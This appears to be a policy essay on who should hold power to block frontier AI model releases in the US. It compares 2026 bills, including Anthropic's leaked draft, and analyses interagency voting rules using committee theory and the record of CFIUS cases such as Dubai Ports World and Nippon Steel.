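Anthropic and its critics disagree mostly about who should have the power to stop a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would give a federal court the final decision.

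Stanciuc (2026) described the draft bill in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. To suspend a model, Commerce would have to petition the court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

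Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, and he thought the bill would probably make a blocking order harder to get than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the bill for not licensing evaluators, which would let them compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

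After the June shutdown, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. A court would make the government organize its evidence, and an official with a grudge could not act alone. But a judge would have to independently assess classified cyber tests, perhaps within hours, and the draft would give no weight to the judgment of the specialists who ran them. A statute could instead let Commerce impose a short emergency order and require a court to confirm it within days. That would preserve independent review without delaying protection for the public. Anthropic later said its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim reported that the company also suggested future proposals would address some other criticisms.

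The same question seems to have held up a bill in the Senate. In September, negotiators were discussing whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft also included a power to block models. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, relaying Punchbowl, attributed a delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek or issue injunctions.

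#### The bills of December 2026

By early December, three more ambitious bills had been proposed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
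|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill, S. 2938 | Energy, through compulsory testing before deployment | Pending; sponsors sought a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in Commerce, relying on independent evaluators | First version introduced in July; Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce, whose approval a developer would need before release | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
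| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside AI companies | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, on a petition from Commerce | Leaked in October; the company promised revisions |
| Rasser's review agency | A new statutory agency | Published proposal, not a bill |

The FRONTIER Act began with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) listed Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Trahan among the bill's sponsors. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by 4 December, though Trahan said they were still talking. The release that Targeted News Service carried on Schiff's bill named no co-sponsor in its opening lines. Hashim and colleagues counted the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three.

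Any of them will be hard to pass. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress takes office in January will have to start again.

An office inside Commerce is closer to a lead agency than to the new regulator its sponsors describe. Its head would work for a cabinet secretary whom the President can dismiss and who would still manage trade and industry policy. Other departments would have only as much influence as the consultation clauses gave them. The office would also take time to set up. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Frontier developers released several generations of models in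 less time than that in 2025 and 2026.

### Choosing members and advisers

A department has a strong claim to a vote if it is responsible for a harm the decision could cause, or would have to carry the decision out. For the release of a model with strong cyber abilities, those departments include Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security. Energy also has a strong claim if the body considers nuclear risks, as does the Department of Health and Human Services if it considers biological ones. In Rosen and O’Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, their colleague Theo Bearman argued that the government should look beyond cyber capabilities to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to a model's ability to speed up AI research. A body with that wider scope but the June order's membership would exclude some of the relevant experts.

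Decisions about compute access need a somewhat different group of agencies. State has a stronger claim to a seat, because limits on chips and cloud services affect allied governments and need their help. CISA has less to contribute to a decision about a data centre in Malaysia than to one about a model that can attack hospital networks. One body could handle both kinds of decision with a small permanent membership and extra voting members for each type of case, provided the charter names the extra members in advance so that the chair can't choose voters to suit the result.

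Non-voting seats suit offices that supply evidence. The Director of National Intelligence is a non-voting member of CFIUS, so analysts can report a threat without having to defend a policy position. CAISI could hold a similar seat and supply evidence about AI models. It is harder to decide whether White House offices should vote. Their advice can help coordinate the departments, but other members may take a presidential aide's vote as an instruction, and that vote would weaken any later appeal to the President.

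Outside testers could add a further check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the June order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while government agencies kept the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but several depend on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. Using testers from an Energy Department laboratory or a second sponsor would help reduce this dependence on the Defense Department.

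### Who should chair

Commerce is the usual choice, and it has the best practical case. It has CAISI and the standards institute, it runs export licensing, and its staff already work with AI companies. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have the institute write safety standards in coordination with other agencies (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would put CAISI in charge of a system of private auditors, according to LawAI. Commerce's weakness is that its duty to promote American industry conflicts with its role as a regulator. The conflict is sharpest over chips, where exporters' sales depend directly on its licensing decisions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, amid an inquiry into the diversion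 of Nvidia chips to China.

Treasury has chaired CFIUS for decades and knows how to run a committee whose members disagree about security. It has no comparable expertise in testing models, though it leads the new clearinghouse for software flaws. Its concern for investment and markets could also incline it towards approval.

The Defense Department has the NSA's technical skill and access to classified intelligence. But it is also a customer for the same models and has its own uses for unpatched software flaws, so it has a reason to want strong cyber models early and to keep them from others. Its unlawful measures against Anthropic would also make some developers doubt its fairness. Homeland Security would bring a more defensive outlook through CISA, but it has little experience with nuclear or biological risks.

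The Department of Energy has less of a stake in AI sales than Commerce and less in offensive hacking than Defense. Its laboratories can test dangerous capabilities in secure facilities. Christopher Covino, another colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, also pointed to the laboratories' experience with infrastructure operators. But Energy has not run a licensing system for commercial software, and it uses AI heavily in its own research. It would need lawyers and case managers before it could chair a body with strict deadlines.

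A White House chair's closeness to the President could help it get reluctant departments to take part faster than any other chair could. The National Cyber Director is the most plausible candidate, because the Senate confirms that official and Congress can expect testimony. But the same closeness would make it harder to tell a security judgement from a political favour. Some already suspect such favours in the choice of early users for new models.

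For model releases, Energy has the fewest conflicts of interest, but Commerce has the most usable administrative machinery. If Congress chooses Commerce, as the December bills would, it can reduce the conflict of interest by requiring the secretary to publish a reason for any release that goes ahead despite a written objection from Defense, Energy or Homeland Security. For compute access, where Commerce's conflict is greatest, another option suggested by the British change of 2023 is to keep the licensing staff in Commerce but appoint a chair from outside the department.

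## Choosing a voting rule: consensus, majority or a deciding chair

Besides naming the members and the chair, a charter has to set out how they reach a decision. Any body that rules on model releases or chip sales will approve some dangerous cases and block some harmless ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but changing the voting rule usually reduces one and increases the other. If any single agency can stop a release, very few dangerous models will get through, but the agencies will also block many harmless ones.

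### Counting the errors

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how a group's decision rule combines its members' mistakes. In their model, each member of a committee examines a project and reports only yes or no, and the committee accepts the project if enough members say yes. The same arithmetic works for objections. If each of n members objects independently with probability p, the chance that at least k of them object is

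P(at least k object) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. The sum adds the chance of exactly k objections to the chance of exactly k + 1, and so on up to n.

Suppose four agencies judge each case independently, and each objects to a dangerous case with probability 0.7 and to a harmless one with probability 0.2. These rates are assumed for illustration. If one objection is enough to block a case, the body stops 99.2% of dangerous cases, because the probability that all four agencies miss one is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. It also stops 59.0% of harmless cases, because the probability that all four pass one is 0.8⁴, or 41.0%. The table gives the results for each rule and the average counts for 1,000 cases, 50 of them dangerous.

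| Objections needed to block | Dangerous cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped | Dangerous cases approved, of 50 | Harmless cases blocked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.2% | 59.0% | 0.4 | 561 |
| Two | 91.6% | 18.1% | 4 | 172 |
| Three | 65.2% | 2.7% | 17 | 26 |
| Four | 24.0% | 0.2% | 38 | 2 |

A single official with the same judgement as one of these agencies would approve 15 dangerous cases and block 190 harmless ones. Four agencies would make fewer errors of both kinds if two objections were required to block a case, which is the basic argument for having a committee.

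Whether blocking should require one objection or two depends on the cases where exactly one agency objects. In the example, there are about 393 of these, and blocking them all would stop about 4 dangerous cases and wrongly block about 389 harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if approving a dangerous case does more than about 103 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. By the same reasoning, requiring two objections is better than requiring three if the ratio is above about 11. The ratio might be well below 103 for a licence for a few older chips, but it would probably be far above 103 for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

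Sah and Stiglitz proved that a committee should demand more approvals when the projects before it are worse on average. If 500 of the 1,000 cases were dangerous instead of 50, a lone objection would justify a block once a mistaken approval did about 5.4 times as much harm as a mistaken block. A body that sees only cases flagged by its staff should therefore give a lone objection more weight than a body that reviews every new model.

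Adding members also changes the result. If the Department of Health and Human Services joined the four agencies to judge biological risks, with the same error rates, a one-objection rule would stop 99.8% of dangerous cases instead of 99.2%, and 67.2% of harmless ones instead of 59.0%. Sah and Stiglitz found that the number of approvals needed should rise as a committee grows, but by less than one for each new member. A one-objection rule requires one more approval for each new member, so a charter that keeps the rule while adding seats becomes stricter than its drafters probably intended.

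Agencies can also review a case one after another and stop at the first objection. In the example, this leads to the same decisions with about 2,875 reviews for the 1,000 cases, instead of the 4,000 needed if every agency examines every case. But four reviews of 30 days each could take 120 days. For models that developers want to release within weeks, the agencies would have to work in parallel and accept the extra reviews.

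### When the agencies share the same evidence

The figures in the table depend heavily on the agencies judging each case independently. If all four rely on one developer's safety report and draw the same conclusion from it, they will all object or all approve. Every voting rule, whether it takes one objection or two to block a case, then stops 70% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones, the same as a single official would.

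Real agencies would fall somewhere between these extremes, since they can read the same report differently. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) covers this situation. It assumes that the jurors each interpret one shared body of evidence. In the older theory of juries, each juror gets a separate clue to the truth, so a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right majority verdict. When the evidence is shared, adding jurors corrects mistakes of interpretation but cannot correct misleading evidence, such as an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the crime scene. If developers' reports were misleading in one dangerous case in ten, a majority of agencies that read nothing else could not be right in more than 90% of dangerous cases, however many voted. Adding a second agency that ran its own tests would improve decisions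 more than adding five that studied the developer's tests.

Members can also vote alike because someone has told them how to vote. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines this risk through the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases in Talmudic law. Under one of its rules, a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused. Dewan argues that the rule makes sense if a powerful person might control the judges. Controlled judges would all vote to convict, so a single vote to acquit is a sign that the judges were free.

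In the four-agency example, fairly small pressure is enough to produce this effect. Normally, four approvals are about 51 times as likely for a harmless case as for a dangerous one, while three approvals and one objection are about 5.4 times as likely. If there is a 10% chance that the White House has told every agency to approve regardless of the facts, the ratio for four approvals drops to about 4.4, making unanimous approval weaker evidence of safety than a three-to-one vote. An AI body still shouldn't reject every release that all its members support, and Dewan's model assumes a controller who controls all the judges at once. But whoever writes the body's charter should not treat an unbroken record of agreement as proof that the members examined the cases well. The Sanhedrin had its most junior judges vote first, before they could defer to senior ones, and an interagency body could easily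 do the same.

### Members who think ahead

The arithmetic also assumes that each agency votes on what it finds, but an agency that considers how its vote will affect the outcome may not. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled this in 1998 for juries that can convict only unanimously. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that whenever the vote matters, everyone else has seen signs of guilt, and so vote to convict. According to *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000), Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that this behaviour makes juries under the unanimity rule more likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty.

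An agency with a weak worry about a model would face the same temptation if approval had to be unanimous. Its objection would matter only if the other three agencies had found nothing wrong. In the example, about 99% of cases with a lone objector are harmless, so the agency might well decide that its worry was a false alarm and approve. If the others reason the same way, their approval no longer shows that they found nothing, and the body will stop fewer than 99.2% of dangerous cases. Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic members and concluded that they would vote honestly if their judgement was good enough. But their proof compared only votes that depended on the member's findings, so it left out an agency that approves whatever it finds.

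Coughlan replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer that real juries can fail to reach a verdict, which leads to a new trial, and that jurors talk before they vote. With either feature added to the model, Coughlan found conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces the fewest mistaken verdicts. Officials also talk before they vote, so Feddersen and Pesendorfer's pessimistic result need not hold for them. But talking helps less when the speakers want different things. Commerce and Defense weigh a lost sale against a military risk differently, and each may describe its evidence selectively to move the other. Requiring every agency to file written findings before it learns the others' positions would make such selective description harder.

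The model also assumes that members share a goal and disagree only about facts, but departments have different priorities. If they differ in how much risk they will accept, a one-objection rule gives control to the most cautious department, and a rule that requires every member to object gives control to the least cautious. Requiring two or three objections gives control to departments in the middle, which is a reason to prefer those rules apart from their error rates.

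### The cost of reaching agreement

Voting rules also affect how long members bargain and what they bargain about. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) weighs the harm members suffer when the group decides against their interests against the time and effort of reaching agreement. As a rule requires more members to agree, the harm falls and disappears under unanimity, but the time and effort increase, steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

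Bargaining becomes very difficult near unanimity because the group can't replace a holdout. Each member can demand a lot in return for its consent, so the most stubborn member gets the most. If the group needs only a majority, the others can turn to someone else. Buchanan and Tullock gave the example of towns where the owners of 20% of nearby properties could stop a change to a zoning rule. A builder there needed consent from 80% of the neighbours, which was much easier to get than consent from all of them because no single neighbour could hold out for a large payment.

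If a single objection on an AI body could block a chip licence, Defense could hold one up until Commerce gave way on an unrelated regulation. If blocking took two objections, Defense would first have to find an ally. Buchanan and Tullock had in mind citizens pursuing their own interests, and officials may be more restrained. Still, departments compete over budgets and authority, and a veto gives them leverage in those disputes even when the licence itself is harmless.

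Giving the decision to one person removes the need for bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, accepted that this is the most efficient arrangement if only the time and effort of reaching a decision matter, but pointed out that it leaves everyone else exposed to the decider's choices. A deciding chair with a duty to hear the members, like the chair of the Operating Committee for export licences, is a compromise between individual and collective decision-making.

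Such a chair could do better or worse than any of the rules in the table. A chair who ignored the members would do as well as the single official in the example, approving 15 dangerous cases and blocking 190 harmless ones. But one who listened could use information that a vote count leaves out. One objection from Energy, backed by a laboratory test showing that a model gives useful advice on weapons design, should count for more than two objections from agencies that have read the same news story. The chair could also demand more certainty for a model with dangerous biological abilities than for a routine update. However, any bias in the chair would affect every case. If Commerce supplied the chair and the chair leaned towards approving sales, the other agencies could correct this only by appealing.

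### Consensus to approve and consensus to block

Officials often say that a body "decides by consensus" without specifying what happens when consensus fails. Depending on that default, consensus can be either the strictest or the most permissive rule in the table. In the four-agency example, if all members must agree before a release can go ahead, one objection blocks it, and the body stops 99.2% of dangerous cases and 59.0% of harmless ones. If all members must agree before the body can stop a release, blocking it takes four objections, and the body stops 24.0% of dangerous cases and 0.2% of harmless ones.

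International trade law has required consensus first to adopt a ruling and later to reject one. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, countries had to agree unanimously to adopt a panel's ruling on a dispute, so the losing country could block it. Governments reversed the rule when they created the World Trade Organization (WTO), as *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains. A panel's ruling now fails only if every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it, so the losing country can no longer block it alone.

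The WTO kept the older consensus rule, which lets a single member block a decision, for adding new agreements to its rules. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making* describes repeated attempts in 2024 and early 2025 to add an agreement on investment. One member kept blocking it, and South Africa and Türkiye later joined in. In February 2025 these countries and a few others also blocked a request from 66 members to add an agreement on electronic commerce. The objectors may have had good reasons, but the rule did not require them to persuade anyone else.

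CFIUS needs consensus to clear a deal, so any member agency can withhold clearance. If several agencies each have their own power to approve, one agency's approval is enough, and this arrangement can arise without anyone choosing it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when each member of a well-meaning group can go ahead alone, the group acts more often than it should. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member has often made the largest mistake.

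If each agency has its own power to restrict a model, the most alarmed agency decides. Commerce acted under such a power against Anthropic in June 2026. A voting rule will have little effect if members can still impose or waive restrictions outside the body. The charter, or the statute behind it, has to specify which of those powers a member may use only after a vote.

It also helps if the rule states which act needs the votes. "The body may approve a release only if no more than one member objects" leaves little room for argument. "The body shall act by majority vote" is less clear, because a body of four can split evenly. Two objections are enough to block a release if approval needs a majority, but it takes three if refusal needs one. In the example, that difference alone raises the number of dangerous cases approved from 4 to 17.

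### Different rules for tightening and loosening

A body's voting rule can make one decision easier to reach than its opposite. In capital cases, the Sanhedrin could acquit by a majority of one but needed a majority of at least two to convict. In disputes over money, a majority of one was enough for either side. Unlike a payment, an execution cannot be reversed. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argued that when a decision could severely damage a member, a rule close to unanimity is worth the extra bargaining.

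American export controls already set different voting thresholds for adding a party to a list and for removing one. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the End-User Review Committee can add a party to the Entity List by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. The committee also keeps a list of validated end-users, trusted foreign buyers who can receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to add a buyer to this list but only a majority to remove one. BIS (2024) opened the programme to data centres that need advanced chips, so the rule now applies to some decisions about compute access.

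On both lists, it takes fewer votes to restrict a buyer than to trust one, because the agencies can lift a mistaken restriction but cannot recall chips already delivered. In the example, a lone objection should be enough to block an approval once a mistaken approval is about 103 times as bad as a wrongful block. Harm that nobody can undo makes a mistaken approval worse, possibly enough to pass that threshold.

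The disadvantage is that past decisions, including wrong ones, become hard to change. Suppose the four agencies in the example need three votes to restrict a company and four to lift the restriction. A company that one or two agencies distrust will keep its current status, so two companies with identical records could face opposite treatment for years because of an old vote. A harmless company that was already restricted would have only a 41.0% chance of having the restriction lifted at any one review. Applying again would hardly improve its chances if the agencies consulted the same file.

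For AI decisions, whether the stricter rule applies should therefore depend on whether the step is reversible, which the labels "approve" and "restrict" indicate only roughly. A single well-supported objection could reasonably block the publication of a model's weights until the objector gave way or lost an appeal. For a hosted model, requiring two objections would be more sensible. Chip shipments are closer to publishing weights, and cloud rentals, though only partly reversible, are closer to hosted models.

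For the reversible steps, the body could still pause a release when one agency objected, and block it only if a second agency agreed after further tests. If the tests changed no one's mind, the body would still wrongly block 172 of the 950 harmless cases and would delay another 389. In return, the agencies would re-examine nearly all of the 4 dangerous cases that a plain two-objection rule would approve. A pause can also do permanent harm if defenders need the model against an attack already under way, so the chair should then be able to let selected defenders use it while the tests continue.

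## CFIUS: what consensus has produced

Companies filed 2,263 deal notices with CFIUS between 2016 and 2025, and presidents had to decide only nine of them. By contrast, a consensus rule would stop 87% of harmless deals if each of the committee's nine voting members objected to them as often as the agencies in the four-agency example. Either members object far less often than the example assumes, or they settle their objections before a case reaches the President, and the committee's history contains evidence of both.

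### How a case moves through the committee

Suppose a foreign investment fund wants to buy an American company that runs data centres for AI developers. The fund and the company send Treasury a written notice describing the deal. For a simpler deal, they can file a short declaration instead. Most filings are voluntary, but companies have a reason to file because a deal the committee clears normally gets a "safe harbour" from later review. According to CFIUS, Treasury staff check that a notice is complete before sending it to the committee's other members.

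The Treasury Secretary names a lead agency, perhaps Defense in this example, to handle the case with Treasury. Any member can make its own inquiries, but it must talk to the companies through the lead agency or with the lead agency present. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to analyse the threat the deal poses and must identify any gaps in the intelligence.

The members then assess threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is the buyer's intention and ability to do harm, for example through ties to a foreign intelligence service. The vulnerability is whatever the American business exposes, in this case the machines on which developers store their models' weights. The consequence is the damage that exploiting the vulnerability would cause, such as a foreign government obtaining copies of the models. A hostile buyer of a chain of car washes might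 pose little risk, because the business exposes almost nothing of value to a spy.

If a risk remains after the first review, the committee opens an investigation. An agency that wants to attach conditions must first give the other members a written statement of the risk and the measures it considers reasonably necessary. Once the committee approves the measures, the lead agency negotiates them with the companies. For the data centres, the conditions might keep the fund's staff out of the server rooms and require a government-approved security officer. The committee may accept conditions only if it determines that they resolve the security concern, and it must consider whether they will work and whether officials can verify and enforce them. It then clears the deal or refers it to the President.

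### The rules for disagreement and for signing

The rules on disagreement come partly from the statute and partly from *Executive Order 11858*, which President Bush amended in 2008. If even one member objects after the first review, the committee must investigate. A member that still has a concern must recommend that the committee suspend the deal, refer it to the President or impose conditions. That member must also propose or contribute to a written analysis of the risk.

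If the committee cannot reach consensus on that recommendation, the statute requires the members who support an alternative to justify it in writing and, "as appropriate", to supply their own risk analysis. Under the order, if the members cannot decide whether to recommend blocking the deal, they must send the President a report and ask for a decision. Neither the statute nor the order allows a majority to outvote a minority.

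The statute also sets the rank at which officials must take certain steps.

| Step | Who is responsible | Lowest rank to which they can delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Certify to Congress that a deal cleared after the first review raises no unresolved concern | Treasury Secretary and head of the lead agency | A Senate-confirmed official in each department |
| Certify the same after an investigation | Treasury Secretary and head of the lead agency | The deputy head of each department |
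| Skip the investigation of a deal that would give a foreign government control | Treasury Secretary and head of the lead agency, jointly | The deputy head of each department |
| Open a review that the companies did not request | The committee | A deputy secretary or an appropriate under secretary |

Only Treasury and the lead agency sign the certificate. Every other member must designate a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, or an equivalent official, for its CFIUS work, but the statute does not require that person to approve every case. In the data-centre example, Energy's consent could therefore come from someone ranked well below the officials who certify the deal for Treasury and Defense.

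### How Treasury's definition narrowed the veto

Long before 2008, any member could formally veto closing a case without an investigation, because the earlier version of the order, which appears in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*, required a unanimous decision to do so. Yet GAO's *Defense Trade* (2005) reports only eight investigations among 451 acquisitions notified between 1997 and 2004.

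GAO attributed the small number partly to how Treasury and some other members defined a threat. They looked for export-controlled technology, classified contracts or specific damaging intelligence about the buyer. Defense, Justice and Homeland Security also worried about foreign control of communications networks and the loss of suppliers of weapons parts. When an agency objected on those grounds, Treasury could reply that the objection did not concern national security.

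Treasury also applied a strict test before it would open an investigation. It required essentially what the law required for the President to block a deal, which was credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and no other adequate law to deal with the threat. Defense officials objected that investigations were meant to find out whether a deal met that test. Agencies had to raise their concerns by the 23rd day of what was then a 30-day review, and one Defense official said this left analysts three to ten days to study a deal.

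In one case, Defense got its conditions in the resulting compromise but lost much of its power to enforce them. It feared that a foreign purchase would endanger its supply of specialised integrated circuits, which it used in drones and code-making equipment. Treasury called this concern a matter of industrial policy. Treasury and several other members refused to let an agreement between the company, Defense and Homeland Security mention the committee. The agreement went ahead, but without a provision containing strong enforcement language.

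When agencies needed more time, the committee generally suggested that the company withdraw its notice and file again. This did little harm if the purchase was still pending, because the company had to refile before it could safely close the deal, but a company that already owned the American business had little reason to refile. GAO found one such company that had withdrawn for a second time four years earlier, with questions about export controls still unresolved. In another case, the committee let the buyer of an internet backbone company withdraw because members were busy with a different acquisition. More than two years later, the buyer had not refiled, and the committee had not asked it to.

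Treasury rejected these findings, replying that no agency defined national security for the others, that senior officials from every member agency had agreed to each decision, and that GAO had mistaken vigorous debate for a lack of consensus. GAO's evidence has limits. It studied nine acquisitions in depth, chosen partly on the advice of member agencies, so its sample probably contained more disputes than usual, and it did not try to judge whether the committee had reached the right result. But Treasury's denial that the committee encouraged withdrawals is hard to accept, because letters in five of the cases cited the government's need for more time as the reason for withdrawing.

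Both accounts could be accurate. Every agency may have agreed in the end, after some had learned that the chair would not treat their concerns as grounds for an investigation. The same could happen in an AI body if its chair decided that only cyber risks counted and the Energy Department wanted to object over nuclear ones. A charter can prevent this by letting each member decide whether its concern falls within the body's remit, at least when the question is whether to start an investigation.

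### Dubai Ports World: agreement below cabinet level

The next controversy involved a deal on which every member agreed. In late 2005 Dubai Ports World, owned by the government of Dubai, offered to buy P&O, a British firm that operated terminals at several American ports. The Treasury Department's *CFIUS and the Protection of the National Security* (2006) gives the timeline. The companies contacted the committee on 17 October and briefed security officials two weeks later. The committee asked for an intelligence assessment on 2 November and received it about a month later. The companies filed on 16 December, and on 17 January 2006 all 12 members agreed to let the purchase proceed.

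Homeland Security used its position to obtain concessions. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Examination of the Exon-Florio Amendment* (2007), the record of a March 2006 hearing, Assistant Secretary Stewart Baker said that the department had never before asked for such assurances in a port deal. The companies promised to stay in security programmes that were voluntary for everyone else, and to open the records of their American operations on written request, without a subpoena. Baker pointed out that the purchase covered 24 of about 800 regulated facilities in the ports concerned, and that the Coast Guard and customs officers would remain in charge of security.

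Few senior officials knew about any of this. The Washington Times (2006) reported that neither President Bush nor Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff, whose department led the review, had heard about the approval. A department spokesman explained that no agency had objected. An objection would have led to an investigation and a notice to cabinet secretaries. At the Defense Department, the Army, the Navy, the NSA and others studied the deal, but the most senior official consulted was a deputy under secretary.

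Members of Congress from both parties were furious when they learned of the approval. Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the hearing, cited a Coast Guard assessment that "many intelligence gaps" prevented an overall judgement of the threat. The Coast Guard said the passage came from a longer document, which had concluded that the purchase itself posed no significant threat. In written testimony, Baker (2006) said he fully stood behind the decision not to investigate further.

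Senators also argued that the committee had broken the law. A 1992 amendment required an investigation if a buyer controlled by a foreign government sought a business whose purchase "could affect" national security. Senators read this as making an investigation automatic in such cases, while successive administrations had read it as requiring one only if the committee's first review found a risk. Deputy Treasury Secretary Robert Kimmitt told the hearing that the committee had investigated one of 46 such purchases under President Clinton and four of 46 under President Bush through 2005.

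Dubai Ports World asked for a second, longer review, but opposition in Congress continued and the company agreed to give up the American terminals. The committee may well have judged the security risk correctly, but its mistake was to escalate cases only if someone objected. The officials who handled this case all agreed, so nobody more senior had to consider how the public would react to a company owned by a Gulf government running terminals in New York and Miami.

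Congress responded with the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007. It required senior officials to certify each clearance, and it required an investigation of any purchase by a foreign government unless Treasury and the lead agency agree at deputy level or higher that the deal is safe. It also required an annual report on all cases. For withdrawn cases, it adopted three safeguards that GAO had proposed in 2005: temporary protections, a timetable for refiling and a way to track what the company does in the meantime. The Treasury Department's *CFIUS Reform* (2008) describes the executive order that followed, which stated expressly that any member could trigger an investigation.

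An AI body could face the same problem if every agency's technical staff considered a model safe but a foreign government had paid to develop it. The body's charter could list a few kinds of cases that must go to a deputy secretary even if nobody objects.

### Nippon Steel: one deal and two presidents

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for about $15 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale. In March 2024, during an election campaign, President Biden said U.S. Steel should remain under American ownership. CFIUS told the companies that summer that the purchase could reduce the domestic supply of steel for critical industries. The companies withdrew their notice and refiled in September, which postponed a decision until after the election. On 23 December the committee told Biden that its members could not reach consensus, and on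 3 January 2025 he blocked the purchase.

The companies challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. They alleged that Biden had decided the matter in advance for political reasons, and that the committee had never seriously negotiated over the conditions they offered. The agencies' own positions are publicly known only at second hand. Press reports described the US Trade Representative as opposed to the sale and Treasury, State and Defense as more willing to clear it. If those reports are right, Defense, which buys the military's weapons, was less worried about the steel supply than the Trade Representative's office, which handles trade talks.

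The court never ruled. President Trump, who had also opposed the sale during the campaign, ordered a new review in April 2025. He told the committee to report each member's position and the reasons for it, which an ordinary clearance does not require. In June, he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government a "golden share", a single share with special powers but no right to profits. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production abroad or cut Nippon Steel's promised investment. The Congressional Research Service lists Biden's order among 11 presidential prohibitions since 1990, two of which presidents ultimately did not enforce.

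Between January and June, neither Japan's status as an ally nor the steelworks changed. The second decision rested on stronger conditions, which might have satisfied some of the members who had held out. But several of those conditions have little obvious connection with national security. It is hard to see, for example, how a change of company name could endanger the supply of steel for warships. The conditions also give the government more control over the company than an ordinary mitigation agreement would. Much of that control comes from the share. Trump can use its powers personally while in office, and they pass to Treasury and Commerce afterwards.

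The case also shows a weakness in having the President break deadlocks. Once a President has announced a preference, members that share it have little reason to compromise, because a deadlock sends the case to someone who agrees with them. Members that disagree with the President have a strong reason to give way early. In 2024 an agency that opposed the sale could expect to win by refusing to compromise. The same would happen on an AI body if the President had publicly promised to keep a particular company's chips out of China, or to get them in.

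### What the annual figures add

The Dubai Ports World and Nippon Steel cases became famous because something went wrong. The committee's statistics also cover ordinary cases, and they differ sharply between the two periods in the table. The table combines GAO's figures for 1997 to 2004 with those CFIUS published in August 2026 for the ten years to 2025. It counts notices, so a deal that a company withdrew and refiled appears more than once.

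| | 1997–2004 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 470 | 2,263 |
| Investigations | 8 (1.7% of notices) | 1,261 (56%) |
| Notices withdrawn during an investigation | 6 | 536 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 9 |
| Notices for each presidential decision | 235 | 251 |

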